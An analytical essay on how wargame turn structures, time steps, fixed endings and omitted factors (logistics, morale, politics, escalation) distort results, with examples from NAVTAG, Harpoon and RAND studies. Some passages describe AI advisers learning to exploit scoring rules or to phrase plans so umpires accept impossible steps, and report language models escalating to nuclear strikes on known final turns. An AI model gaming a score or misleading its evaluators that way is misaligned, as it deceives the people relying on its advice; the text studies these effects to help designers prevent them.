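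With alternating turns, Blue moves all its units while Red waits, and then Red moves. Red can't react during Blue's move, but afterwards it can often see exactly where Blue's units went. With simultaneous turns, both sides write orders and an umpire carries them out together. Neither side gets to move while the other waits, but neither can change its orders until the turn ends, even if an enemy column appears in front of its units.

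Many computer simulations update every position and loss at fixed time steps, so they can miss anything that begins and ends between two updates. In event-driven games, the clock jumps to the next event that matters, such as a ship entering radar range. Such games can time reactions precisely, but only to events that the designers thought to list, and players who see the clock stop can guess that something has happened.

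### Free movement

In an alternating game with six-hour turns, a Blue column marching at 4 km/h covers 24 km before Red can move anything. The column can therefore take a bridge 24 km away even if a Red battalion that marches at the same speed is only 10 km from the bridge.

In reality, Red might see the column after two hours and need one more to react. That leaves three hours before the column arrives, enough to march 12 km, so the battalion would reach the bridge half an hour ahead of it. Blue's dash exploits the rules, and it fails if the designers shorten the turns to three hours. The column then covers 12 km, Red moves up to 12 km in its own turn, and the battalion reaches the bridge first.

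In reality the column covers 12 km before Red starts to move. With turns of T hours it covers 4T km, so the turn structure gives it 4(T − 3) km that it shouldn't have:

| Length of turn | Column's march before Red may move | Difference from reality |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 24 km | +12 km |
| 4 hours | 16 km | +4 km |
| 3 hours | 12 km | 0 |
| 2 hours | 8 km | −4 km |
| 1 hour | 4 km | −8 km |

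When turns are shorter than three hours, the error favours Red. With one-hour turns, Red can respond an hour before anyone would have seen the column. Designers who shorten the turns therefore also need rules for spotting the enemy and for the delay in giving orders. With those rules and one-hour turns, Red moves after three hours, as it should. With two-hour turns, Red has to wait until the second turn ends at hour four, and Blue gains 4 km.

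Modellers need evidence to set the right delay. *Historical Analysis for the Realistic Representation of Time in Combat Simulations* (2004) took timings of orders and key events from operations of 1940–44 and the ground offensive of the 1991 Gulf War, so that modellers could check the pace of their simulated battles.

### The officer who watched the clock

A turn structure can also give a player information. NAVTAG, the Navy Tactical Game, was a training program for an early microcomputer. Coleman and Johnston describe it in *Application of Commercial Personal Computer Games to Support Naval Training Requirements* as a menu-driven game in which opposing players took turns commanding mainly American and Soviet ships, submarines and aircraft. They thought that the turn-taking and lack of graphics limited its realism.

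Weuve and colleagues describe a naval officer who played NAVTAG with his radars off. The program usually ran in two-minute turns. When it switched to 30-second turns, he knew that missiles were inbound, so he turned on his radars and fired his own missiles at the incoming ones.

A ship's radar can find incoming missiles, but its transmissions can also reveal the ship's location to an enemy. A captain therefore has to choose between staying hidden and getting a warning, yet the officer managed to do both.

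Keeping radars off is a real tactic, but the officer exploited the game by turning his on at a cue that a captain at sea would not have. The program needed shorter turns to track missiles, so he could tell from the change in turn length on the screen that missiles were in flight, although no sensor on his ship had picked them up and no other ship had reported them. If NAVTAG had used 30-second turns throughout, he would have lost this warning, even with every ship, radar and missile unchanged. An AI player that receives the turn length as part of its input could learn the same exploit from its scores.

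The tabletop game *Harpoon* has a similar leak. In *Transitioning to Shorter Turns*, a post on a players' forum, Pete explains that when a fast attacker comes into contact during a 30-minute turn, the players go back to the start of that turn and replay it in three-minute turns, so that too much time doesn't pass after the detection. The attacker is undetected again, but the players remember the detection, so a defender could direct aircraft towards a threat that nobody in the fleet has seen.

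### Moving twice, moving last and knowing the timetable

In some games, players roll dice to decide who moves first. In the Operational Combat Series, a family of board wargames, a turn usually represents half a week, according to *OCS Rules v4.2*. Under *2.0 Sequence of Play*, from the same series, both players roll two dice at the start of each turn, and the higher roller chooses whether to go first or second. A player who went second last turn and goes first this turn gets two full moves in a row.

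If the winner of the roll always chooses to go first, the order flips half the time on average, giving one side a double move. That side can march and fight for the equivalent of a week before the enemy gets a full move. A player can also choose to go second, save fuel, and have an even chance of a double move next turn.

A double move has some basis in reality, because armies do sometimes act twice before a confused enemy can respond. But a commander can only achieve this by disrupting the enemy, whereas the player gets it from a dice roll at a moment known in advance. Replaying the plan with a fixed order of moves would show how much it depended on those rolls.

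A fixed turn order can also be exploited. In the science-fiction miniatures game Warhammer 40,000, according to *The Turn Sequence*, the same player goes first in every round, so nobody moves twice in a row, but the other player always moves last. If a wargame with this order awards points at the end of each round, the side that moves last can score for positions it would soon lose. If Blue moves last, it could drive one truck company onto the port's pier and score for holding the port, although a Red battalion next to the pier would retake it within the hour. The trick is most useful on a known final turn, when Red can't respond. Designers can remove much of the advantage by awarding the points only if Blue still holds the pier after Red's next move.

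Printed reinforcement schedules give players another kind of certainty. In the Operational Combat Series, some units arrive on scheduled turns. A real commander may know that an enemy division is coming, but rarely which day it will arrive. Suppose Blue knows that a Red division will appear on its flank on turn six. Blue can leave the flank empty through turn five and use the troops elsewhere at no risk. If the division were equally likely to arrive on any turn from four to eight, the same plan would have a two in five chance of leaving the flank empty when it arrived. The series partly addresses this by having players roll on a table for some reinforcements.

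### Decisions that nobody made

A military wargame has to end when its players go home, whether or not it has reached a result. In an essay that Weuve and colleagues included as an appendix, Rubel writes that the usual response when a game runs late is to skip a stretch of simulated time. The umpires then have to assume many of the decisions the players would have made, and the players resume in a situation they didn't create.

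Suppose the umpires of the ten-day port exercise play days one and two and then jump to day six. They may assume that Blue kept landing troops at the same rate and that Red didn't counterattack. If a plan would have run out of fuel on day four, they would miss it because nobody played that day. If the jumps are predictable, an adviser could schedule the plan's weakest days to fall inside them.

Some games skip ahead in time at predictable points. Perla and Markowitz describe a game run with Japan at the Naval War College that covered 30 days by alternating one day of play with a jump of nine days. At that rate, players would decide what happened on three days and umpires would decide the other 27. This did little harm to one of the game's aims, letting officers get to know their counterparts, but it would be a poor way to test a supply plan.

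Rubel found that reports on games rarely, if ever, acknowledge the distortion. A common remedy is to divide the game into short, largely separate episodes. This lets directors reach every phase on schedule, but Rubel warns that the episodes often turn into discussions in which no game events occur. Rubel would rather let some games stop early and have later games pick up where they stopped.

Controllers can also make the missing decisions visible. In the Global War Game of 2001, they wrote each planned operation on a large whiteboard and worked backwards to add every step it needed. They told the other side about the steps it would be able to see, so it could respond. If an operation never happened, they left it on the board with the reason.

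### When the time step picks the winner

In computer simulations, the length of the time step can decide a battle. Hillestad, Owen and Blumenthal showed this in *Experiments in Variable-Resolution Combat Modeling* (1993), a RAND study in which 99 tanks attacked 33. The defenders could hit targets 4 km away and the attackers only 3 km away, so the attackers had to cross a kilometre under fire before they could shoot back.

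In a detailed model that tracked every shot, the whole attacking formation took about four minutes to cross this kilometre at 30 km/h. In that time, 33 defending tanks each fired six shots a minute, for a total of 792. On average one shot in eight hit, which was enough to destroy all 99 attacking tanks.

Hillestad and colleagues then used a simpler model with fixed time steps and tried five step lengths at each of five attack speeds. At the lowest and highest speeds, step length made no difference. At intermediate speeds it changed who won, and longer steps favoured the attacker. The model calculated each step's hits from the range at the end of the step, so long steps cut the time during which only the defenders could fire. At 45 km/h, for example, a tank needs 80 seconds to cross the kilometre where only the defenders can fire. A two-minute step would move it from 4 km to 2.5 km at once,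 so the defenders would never get to fire unopposed.

An adviser that used such a model to choose an attack speed could recommend a charge that works only because of the model's time step. Analysts can catch this by halving the time step and running the battle again. If the winner changes, they can't trust the first result.

Time steps also affect detection. An aircraft at 900 km/h covers 15 km in a minute. If the program checks for detections once a minute, the aircraft may cross 12 km of radar coverage between checks and go undetected. *The Effects of Time Advance Mechanism on Simple Agent Behaviors in Combat Simulations* (Al Rowaei, Buss and Leiberman, 2011) compared fixed steps with event-driven time and found that fixed steps could distort detection and even keep simulated units from reaching their destinations.

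In a dissertation of the same year, *The effect of time-advance mechanism in modeling and simulation*, Alrowaie concluded that the way a model advances time can change the recommendations an analyst draws from it, and that modellers often can't see the risk. Yet most agent-based combat models used fixed time steps when Matsopoulos (2007) reviewed the subject. All three works involved Arnold Buss of the Naval Postgraduate School, so they are not fully independent, but the RAND result supports the same conclusion.

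The simulated units in the 2011 paper followed simple behaviours and didn't search for gaps between updates, but a system that learns from its score might find and exploit them. Such a system also benefits if the game clock stops while it computes, because it can compare thousands of plans for a turn that represents 30 seconds. Designers can count computing time as game time, so that a plan that takes 40 seconds to compute starts 40 seconds late, but the result then depends partly on the speed of the computer.

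### Repairs and their side effects

A reaction phase lets the waiting side act during the enemy's turn. In the Operational Combat Series, that side may move released reserves up to half their normal distance. In the bridge example that would be 12 km, exactly as far as Red could really have marched. But the phase comes after the enemy has moved, so Blue would already be on the bridge. And because only reserves can react, a Blue player who knows which units are in reserve can safely march past the others.

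Simultaneous orders remove the free march but reward players for guessing the enemy's orders. Some designers combine them with a chance to react. *Tactical Turn Examination*, another discussion of *Harpoon*, describes a 30-second turn in which players fire the weapons they have given orders to, check for detections, and may then fire weapons that had no orders. A player could gain by giving few orders at the start and waiting to see what is detected.

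The Operational Combat Series also offers simultaneous turns for quiet periods. Its rules ban combat during these turns and tell players not to seek an advantage, because doing so would undo the time savings. An AI player would have to obey the ban, but an appeal to good manners probably wouldn't stop it from seeking an advantage in other ways.

With random activation, players draw markers from a cup to see which formation moves next. Nobody can rely on moving last or twice in a row, but a battalion beside a threatened bridge may stand idle because its marker hasn't been drawn. Players can also exploit the system by counting markers. If each side has five and all of Blue's have been drawn, Red knows that it will make every remaining move of the turn. Leaving a few markers in the cup at the end of each turn would make the count less reliable.

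The computer game *Flashpoint Campaigns: Red Storm* gives the two sides command cycles of different lengths, so one can issue orders more often than the other. This represents tempo better than equal turns do. GrogHeads' *Flashpoint Campaigns*, a discussion of the game, notes that this makes it especially valuable to hit enemy headquarters and disrupt their cycle. That is sound military practice, but if the program exaggerates the delay, players will learn to attack headquarters and neglect everything else.

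NAVTAG's leak is hard to repair by adding false switches to 30-second turns. Suppose missiles are inbound in 5 of every 100 two-minute turns, and the designers add false switches in 15 of the other 95. A switch now means missiles only one time in four. But no switch still means no missiles, so the officer can safely keep his radars off for 80 turns and turn them on for the other 20.

The designers could instead hide the clock by having the program use short steps internally and report to players every two minutes. A missile flying at 1,000 km/h would then cover 33 km between reports, and the officer couldn't respond until the next one. Running the whole game in 30-second turns would stop the leak and cut that distance to about 8 km, but the players would have to play four times as many turns.

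## Plans that ignore what happens after the last turn

Shortening the turns doesn't stop a player from exploiting the end of the game. The ten-day port exercise doesn't penalize Blue for being too weak to fight on day eleven, so Blue can use up everything it has left on day ten. The number of turns a player has left is called the horizon, and a plan that wins only because the game ends exploits the horizon.

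### How the end reaches back into earlier turns

Suppose Blue's engineers can repair a damaged pier. Blue loses 2 points on the day of the repair, because the troops who do it can't attack, but on each later day the pier brings in enough supplies to earn 1 point. A repair on day d therefore earns 10 − d points before the game ends on day ten. Blue gains overall if it repairs the pier by day seven, breaks even on day eight, and loses points on days nine and ten. A commander who expected the war to last another month would repair the pier on any of these days.

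The general calculation is called backward induction. Write V_t(s) for the most points Blue can still earn from turn t onwards if it has forces and supplies s. Then

V_t(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + V_{t+1}(s′) ],

where r(s, a) is what action a earns this turn and s′ is what it leaves Blue with. After the last day V_11(s) = 0 for every s, whether Blue has a whole fleet or one rowing boat. The best action on day ten therefore ignores s′ completely. The best action on day nine values s′ only for what it can earn on day ten, and so on back to the start.

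The same reasoning can undo cooperation between opponents. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) includes a short proof for a game in which donors can give up an amount c of their own payoff to help someone else. At the last step, helping can't bring anything in return, so the donor refuses. At the step before, the donor knows that the last donor will refuse whatever happens, so helping is pointless there too, and the same holds for every earlier step. The argument also applies to a truce that Blue and Red both expect to lapse on day ten.

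### Games that stop on schedule

Weuve and colleagues count it as a fault when a scenario ends too early to explore the results of the players' actions. If the port exercise stops on the day the port falls, nobody finds out whether Blue could have held it. They also list the opposite fault, a scenario too large for players to make meaningful decisions in the time available. A designer who has the players for three days can easily cause one of these faults while fixing the other.

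Rubel contrasts such games with chess, which continues until checkmate. American defence games run for a fixed period, from about three days to two or three weeks, so the timing of the last turn may depend on the conference centre's booking rather than on anything to do with the port.

Hobby games usually print the number of the last turn in the rules, so players plan for it. On that turn they empty their garrisons, attack at odds they would have refused earlier in the game and move stray units onto any space that scores. Weuve and colleagues mention historical games that define victory by comparison with the real outcome, so that Germany "wins" if Berlin holds out until October 1945, even if German cities are in ruins. Frank's cadets in gamer mode would have recognized the incentive. It also applies to designing a fleet for a single battle, because the ships need no fuel for the voyage home.

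Designers can discourage a last-turn rush by counting a space only if the unit on it has a supply line, awarding points throughout the game, or deducting points for losses. They can also make the end uncertain, as several past editions of Warhammer 40,000 did. After turn five a player rolled a six-sided die, and the game continued on a 3 or more. After turn six it continued on a 4 or more, and it always stopped after turn seven. Turns five, six and seven were therefore equally likely to be the last, so a player who rushed on turn five had a two-in-three chance of facing the enemy's reply.

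### What the surviving force is worth

A more direct repair is an end-state value, a score for what a side still holds when the game stops. Suppose plan A takes the port quickly, scores 10 points and keeps 20 per cent of Blue's force. Plan B is slower, scores 8 and keeps 70 per cent. With no end-state value, plan A wins. If each surviving tenth of the force is worth w points, the totals are

A: 10 + 2w  
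B: 8 + 7w

and B is better once 5w is more than 2, which means once w exceeds 0.4. At w = 1 the totals are 12 and 15.

Choosing w is a strategic judgment. If the war ends when the port falls, the survivors may matter little to its outcome and w could be close to zero (though their lives would still matter). If Red has three fresh divisions a week's march away, w could be far above 0.4. An analyst can calculate the break-even point but can't get w from the combat tables. It is probably better to tell the commander that B wins if a tenth of the force is worth more than 0.4 points, and let the commander decide, than to hide a value of 1 in the software.

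A large w can also be exploited. Plan C leaves the whole force in harbour and earns only the 10w for preserving all ten tenths of it. That beats plan B once w exceeds about 2.7, and an adviser trained on that score would learn not to fight. Giving every tenth the same value is also crude. If Blue needs three tenths of its force to garrison the port, plan A's two tenths can't hold it, and the third tenth is worth far more than the eighth. Supplies and political standing need values too. For example, a side with every battalion intact but no ammunition shouldn't get the full score.

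### Language models facing a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three language models against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The simulation assigned each action a number that the models didn't see: 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a side with a large enough lead won outright.

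Payne ran 21 games. Nine were open-ended except for a 40-turn maximum. The other twelve had deadlines of 12, 15 or 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline won. The win and loss counts exclude three games in which a model played against itself.

| Model | Won–lost, open-ended | Won–lost, deadline | Average action, open-ended | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 187 | 198 |
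| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its deadline games. The other two models hardly changed their average level of escalation, so Claude's worse record under deadlines seems to be largely due to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 lost to Claude three times without a deadline and beat it three times with one. *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, King's College London's summary of the study, calls this "the deadline effect".

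That name may overstate the deadline's effect. The open-ended games used one scenario about keeping allies and two about a rising power challenging a declining one. The deadline games used four different scenarios, some with much higher stakes. According to the prompt for one, defeat meant the destruction of the models' political system and "all options must be considered". According to the prompt for another, the enemy was about to launch and success required decisive nuclear action. Payne concedes in a footnote that the design can't fully separate the deadline from the rest of the scenario, but thinks the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios to make the deadline the better explanation.

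The timing of GPT-5.2's escalations gives that explanation partial support. In a contest over mineral rights, with no threat to national survival, it was behind Claude on turn 15 of 15. It reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", made a limited nuclear strike and won. In a standoff it threatened a strategic strike on turn 11 of 12, and in the scenario about regime survival it chose a wider nuclear campaign on turn 19 of 20. These look like horizon effects. But in the scenario about an imminent enemy launch, it issued a final nuclear warning by turn 5 of 15. With ten turns left, the prompt's claim that whoever struck first would probably survive explains that choice better than the last turn does. (The simulation's random accidents then raised both the campaign and the warning to full nuclear war, which GPT-5.2 never chose.)

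Payne also reports that GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in earlier rounds of the imminent-launch scenario that didn't enforce the deadline. This is the study's closest thing to a controlled comparison, but Payne doesn't say how many games it included. The deadline probably explains some of the change in GPT-5.2, but there are too few games to tell how much.

The scoring made a late strike attractive whatever the model's motives. Under the simulation's rules, a nuclear exchange could destroy between about 23 and 70 per cent of the conventional forces in one turn, but only territory counted at the deadline. A model that struck on the last turn faced no penalty for those losses or for any retaliation that would have followed.

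### Changing only what players know about the end

A much simpler experiment, in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), isolates the effect of knowing when the game ends. In each period, pairs of models chose between attacking and doing nothing. A lone attacker got the best result and its victim the worst. Any attack ended the game, and every game stopped after ten periods at most. One version of the prompt described the number of periods as unknown, and the other gave it as exactly ten.

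When the models didn't know how long the game would last, 52 of 80 games ended in war, compared with all 80 when they did know. For Anthropic's Sonnet, the count rose from 0 of 20 games to all 20. Some models spelled out the backward induction in their reasoning before they attacked.

When the game's length was known, only one of the 80 wars began in period ten, the last. Chupilkin concludes that the known end often made conflict start earlier, because 60 wars began in the first period. But 51 wars began in the first period even when the length was unknown. Most of the extra wars in the known-length games began between periods three and nine, after some peace. A designer who looks for horizon effects only on the final turn would miss nearly all of them.

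Models also differ in how they play when they know which round is last. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on games that included the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. In ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 per cent of the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20 per cent typically for people. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated at all. These are abstract games with stated payoffs, so the results show that a known last round can change a model's choices, but not how much it would change them in a detailed wargame.

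### Random ends, follow-on games and longer games

If a game has the same chance p of stopping after every day, Blue can expect (1 − p)/p more days. With a 10 per cent chance that is nine days, so repairing the pier is worthwhile on any day, but with a 75 per cent chance it is a third of a day, and the repair is never worthwhile. A random end therefore removes the final rush only if the chance of stopping is low, and then some games will run far beyond their booked time. If the designers add a maximum length, the rush returns on the last possible turn.

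Players also have to consider how likely the game is to end. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) tested games with a 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of stopping. At 75 per cent, Gemini mentioned the time horizon in 146 of 148 explanations, and OpenAI's model in 3 of 10. In one of these, OpenAI's model noted the 75 per cent chance but cooperated anyway to build trust. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that a model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more when the game ended at random than when it had a fixed end, while smaller models behaved the same in both cases.

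Designers can instead fix the length and hide it. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that didn't know a game would last 15 rounds kept cooperating about 90% of the time through the final round. A system trained on thousands of games could learn the usual length from experience, so hiding it would work less well unless the length varied.

A follow-on game starts from the position where the last one stopped. The two tenths of a force that Plan A has left must then face Red's counterattack, so nobody has to guess its value. Rubel wanted institutions to plan for follow-on games by spreading their objectives over a year of games, so that no single game had to reach all of them. The first game's players need to know about the second and have a stake in it. If a different team takes over, the first team has little reason to preserve anything unless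 its score includes how the second team does.

Follow-on games can also help in choosing an end-state value. Suppose Blue holds the port in 60 of 100 follow-on games when it starts with seven tenths of its force, and in 10 of 100 when it starts with two tenths. Each extra tenth then adds, on average, about ten percentage points to its chance of holding the port. Somebody still has to decide how many scoring points the port is worth, but a commander can answer that more easily than how many a tenth of the force is worth. The follow-on game also has a last turn, so the same problem arises there in a weaker form.

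Making the game longer only postpones the problem. In a twenty-day exercise, repairing the pier stops being worthwhile on day eighteen instead of day eight. That is good enough if the sponsor cares about the first ten days and treats the rest as a margin. But it roughly doubles the playing time, and umpires who are short of time may start skipping days. For an AI adviser that practises in software, the extra days take little time, so a longer game is the obvious first step. For officers playing in person, it takes much less time to use an end-state value with its break-even point stated openly. They can then use a single follow-on game to check whether the value was reasonable.

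### When the deadline is real

Real campaigns also have deadlines. Winter closes a pass, a ceasefire takes effect at noon, or enemy reinforcements land on Thursday. Good commanders take such dates into account, so a game that penalized every late push would train them badly.

A late push can make sense before a real deadline if the ground taken can be kept afterwards. The Korean armistice of July 1953 based its demarcation line on where the armies stood, so a hill taken in the last weeks could stay with whoever held it. But on 11 November 1918, some Allied units attacked until the armistice began at eleven, even though Germany had already agreed to evacuate the ground they were fighting for.

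A last-minute push is sound if the deadline would also exist in a real war, the gain will last beyond it, and the remaining force can cope with what comes next. Playing a few days past the deadline will test much of this. If a ceasefire really will freeze the lines around the port on day ten, plan A may be right, and Blue should still hold the port on day thirteen. If Red can ignore the ceasefire, the extra days will show that too.

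The rest of a conflict also continues after the deadline for one prize has passed. In Payne's contest over minerals, the mining permits expired on turn 15 and the winner took the whole concession, so GPT-5.2 had a reason to act before then. But it had just used a nuclear weapon against another nuclear power, which would still have had its missiles on turn 16.

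## Plans that depend on what the model leaves out

When a game stops on day ten, its score doesn't include losses on day eleven. A model can also leave out effects that arise during play, such as the fuel a column burns or the sleep its drivers miss. Every model leaves out most of the world, so an omission is a reason to distrust a result only when the missing factor would hurt some plans more than others.

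Suppose plan C sends tanks from the port far inland, and a model without supply scores it at 0.9. Plan D stops at the nearest hills and scores 0.7. If supply problems would really cost C 0.4 and D only 0.1, the corrected scores are 0.5 and 0.6, and D is the better plan. If they would cost each plan 0.4, the scores fall to 0.5 and 0.3, and C still wins, even though the model has now left out more in total. With M for the model's score and k for the missing cost, the order reverses when

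k(C) − k(D) > M(C) − M(D).

The right-hand side is 0.2 here, so supply has to cost C over 0.2 more than it costs D.

Leaving out a factor that lowers both plans' scores equally can still mislead a commander who has a third choice. If the commander would rather not land than accept a score below 0.6, subtracting 0.4 from both scores doesn't change which landing is better, but it means neither should go ahead.

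The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the American government for Congress, reviewed four computer models of large-scale war in *Models, Data, And War* (1980). The auditors asked whether fuel and ammunition shortages affect infantry and armour equally, and whether smoke hampers tanks as much as helicopters. If so, a model can often leave out shortages and smoke when it compares forces.

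Davis and Blumenthal (1991), in *The Base of Sand Problem*, a critique of American combat models, observed that light infantry divisions always did badly in methods that gave each unit a single strength score. These methods put light infantry at a disadvantage by leaving out terrain. More detailed analysis that allowed for terrain could show the same divisions to be highly cost-effective for certain missions.

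### What becomes too cheap

In a wargame that leaves out logistics, players can move forces far and fast with almost no penalty. Cardenas (2016), in *Logistics Simulation for Long Duration Logistics Wargames*, an Air Force thesis, explains that designers of short games considered logistics irrelevant and wrongly assumed full support throughout. The omission can make Red as well as Blue look more capable than it is. Rocky Mountain Navy's *#Wargame Wednesday* (2022), a hobbyist's blog post, quotes an analysis of the sudden Russian land grabs that Western wargames had portrayed. According to the analysis, Russia had the combat power to take the objectives but would have to pause for supplies and couldn't keep to the games' timetable.

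This gap has narrowed. *Elevation of Logistics in Joint Warfighting*, an article from the US Navy's supply command (NAVSUP), reports that supply under attack is now a key focus of the annual wargame run by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

Leaving out fatigue and morale favours the plans that are hardest on troops, such as three nights of marching followed by an assault. In the RAND study *Will to Fight*, Connable, McNerney and colleagues (2018) found that most American military games and simulations either omit soldiers' willingness to keep fighting or include only minor stand-ins for it. When they added it to a combat simulation, the outcomes always changed, sometimes significantly. That is good evidence that morale affects the results, but including it doesn't always change which plan is better, because it may worsen both plans' results equally.

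One reason to expect unequal losses is that planners treat the two sides differently. *Preventing an Unacknowledged Assumption* (2026) argues that American doctrine covers destroying the enemy's will to fight but never mentions preserving America's own, so planners take American will for granted.

A fixed correction for morale wouldn't be enough. According to Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Multi-Dimensional Modeling for Irregular Warfare*, analysts in August 2021 expected the Afghan government to fight on for at least six months after the American withdrawal, and Western forecasts in February 2022 predicted that Kyiv would fall within six days. The article attributes these errors partly to the Pentagon's habit of modelling hardware more than people. If that is right, the same omission led analysts to overrate the Afghan government and underrate Ukraine.

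Games also leave out people who would object to a plan. Rubel finds that players are more aggressive than real commanders, partly because no lives are at stake and no subordinate protests at being put in unnecessary danger. In Cold War games, Blue often lost its amphibious groups because players had left them exposed.

If a model leaves out intelligence failures, plans that depend on knowing the enemy look safer than they are. Davis and Blumenthal report that major exercises usually held Soviet units to speeds that Western officers found acceptable, although Soviet doctrine called for faster attacks. A Blue plan that needed two extra days to prepare defences would have done well in those exercises, whether or not the real enemy would have allowed that time.

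Omissions can also make a plan look worse than it is. According to Davis and Blumenthal, officers "learned" from wargames that an offensive fails without a big advantage in numbers. The models understated the benefits of surprise, fast manoeuvre and flank attacks, so the results reflected a bold plan's risks but few of its advantages.

A wargame leaves out a plan's political consequences when nobody plays the politicians. In *Then What?*, a series of articles on strategy in wargames, Rubel describes a "strategic vacuum" in American games about campaigns. Blue's commanders receive the scenario and perhaps a campaign plan, and can then generally act as they choose. Red is often weaker in conventional forces, so its players try strategic moves instead. Umpires who can't reconcile these moves with Blue's military orders frequently set them aside and assess the fighting they presume Red would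 do. The game may therefore never show that Blue's plan would collapse if Red split Blue from an ally.

Designers can write rules for politics. Rubel's example is *Persian Incursion*, a board game about an Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear facilities, which uses cards and tables to connect military action with its political effects. Rubel warns that one game's outcome wouldn't reliably indicate how governments would react, but thinks repeated games under the same rules might show how the factors affect one another.

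Bombardment looks better than it should when the model has no civilians. GAO listed the usual measures of a simulated battle's outcome: movement of the front, territory held, soldiers and weapons lost, and ammunition, fuel and supplies used. If those are the only measures, a plan that shells the streets around the port is penalized only for the shells it uses.

### Winning by starting a global war

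Wargames often leave escalation out of the score even when it happens during play. In one game, Blue's players defeated Orange but started a war with Red, and avoiding that war was an unstated victory condition. The starkest example Weuve and colleagues give is a player who wins by starting a global war.

A small penalty would often be enough to change the choice. Suppose one plan defeats Orange in 90 games out of 100 and starts a global war in 10, while a more cautious plan defeats Orange in 70 and starts a global war in 1. If defeating Orange is worth 1 and a global war costs L, the plans are worth

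0.9 − 0.10L and 0.7 − 0.01L.

The cautious plan is better once L exceeds about 2.2. Almost everyone would consider a global war at least three times as bad as beating Orange is good, but a global war subtracts nothing from a score that counts only Orange's defeat.

Weuve and colleagues also describe unstated limits that apply before the fighting starts. For example, players may assume that their government will approve a pre-emptive strike when real politicians probably wouldn't. Designers can state the limit in the instructions or, if the sponsor wants to see whether players think of it themselves, leave it out and still count it in the assessment. If an AI adviser is trained on the results, the score must account for the limit either way.

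### The hand wave

An umpire can create an omission during a game. In the essay appended to Weuve and colleagues' guide, Rubel defines a "hand wave" as letting something happen that breaks the laws of physics or the game's rules because the umpires work at too high a level of abstraction. They may assume a capability that nobody has demonstrated, skip the supply calculations or overrate a unit. In Rubel's example, a Marine brigade joins its stored equipment at sea, which nobody had shown to be possible.

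Hand-waving distorts the comparison between plans when the umpire allows it for only some of them. If the umpire lets plan C's troops meet their tanks at sea but calculates every truckload for plan D, C gains an advantage unrelated to its merits. A player who knows the umpire's habits can encourage this by describing the easy steps in detail and the impossible one in half a sentence. An AI adviser could learn to write the same way if its training rewarded plans that umpires accepted.

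Hand waves are sometimes justified, for instance in a game about equipment that doesn't exist yet. Rubel wants game directors to make umpires record their major assumptions, so that analysts can trace which results depended on them. Without that record, senior officials who read the report probably won't be able to tell. Weuve and colleagues add that an umpire can make the opposite mistake and forbid something realistic.

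### Blue's aircraft at night

Outdated data distort plans just as omissions do. In the same essay, Rubel recalls a large game for students from several war colleges, in which the umpires used a computer model, the RAND Strategic Assessment System (RSAS). Blue's air commanders kept complaining about the results. After extensive digging, the staff found that the program gave Blue's tactical aircraft only 25 per cent effectiveness at night. Someone had apparently written that part of the program years before infrared imaging and night-vision goggles arrived, and it had stayed unchanged while other parts of RSAS were continually updated.

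Suppose a raid would actually destroy 40 targets by day and 36 by night, when the enemy shoots down far fewer aircraft. If the program counts a night raid as a quarter as effective as a day raid, it reports only 10 targets destroyed at night, so Blue will fly by day and take heavier losses. Red, meanwhile, can profit by attacking only at night, which would be a rule exploit.

The staff found the error only because it hurt players who were willing to complain. Rubel hates to think what decisions people may have based on RSAS before then, and warns that such errors are always a risk because programmers reuse old code. Davis and Blumenthal write that military organisations often accepted a new model because it gave the same answers as the old one, only faster, a habit that would make such errors last longer.

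A factor can also be present in a program and have no effect. GAO describes two models of ground and air war, ATLAS and its successor GACAM I, in which air support for ground troops cancelled itself out mathematically, so neither side's air support affected the outcome of a battle. Nobody noticed until a review in 1973. The error applied equally to Blue and Red, but it affected some plans more than others because it wasted every sortie assigned to supporting troops.

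### Is more detail the cure?

The obvious response to a harmful omission is to add the missing factor. Leaving supply out of a model amounts to assuming it has no effect, and a rough guess may well be closer to the truth. Davis (2010) argues in *Paradigm-Level Issues in M&S* for including qualitative "soft" factors, even though critics think this makes a model less rigorous.

Detail can also make a model's assumptions easier to see. Three of the four models that GAO reviewed combined different weapons into index numbers. Those numbers contained judgements about tactics and firing ranges that a user couldn't easily see or change. The fourth, VECTOR, calculated losses from quantities such as a shell's flight time and its chance of hitting, which researchers can measure in laboratories and field trials. GAO thought that with time and supervision VECTOR could become reasonably easy to understand.

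But VECTOR needed 212,250 input values for a run that needed 40,000 in IDAGAM, one of the simpler models. VECTOR's inputs were closer to raw measurements, so the comparison exaggerates how much more research it required, but no commander could check either list. More detail also doesn't guarantee accuracy. A field trial of antitank missiles showed that the digital terrain in detailed battle simulations produced significant errors about which positions had a line of sight to each other. GAO also quotes researchers who found that the preferred weapon could change depending on which of two equally likely terrains was used.

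Davis and Blumenthal complain of a "pro-detail bias" among the organisations that pay for models. A more detailed model has more parameters whose values are uncertain, and those values often produced results that were not credible, such as losses far higher than any in the historical record.

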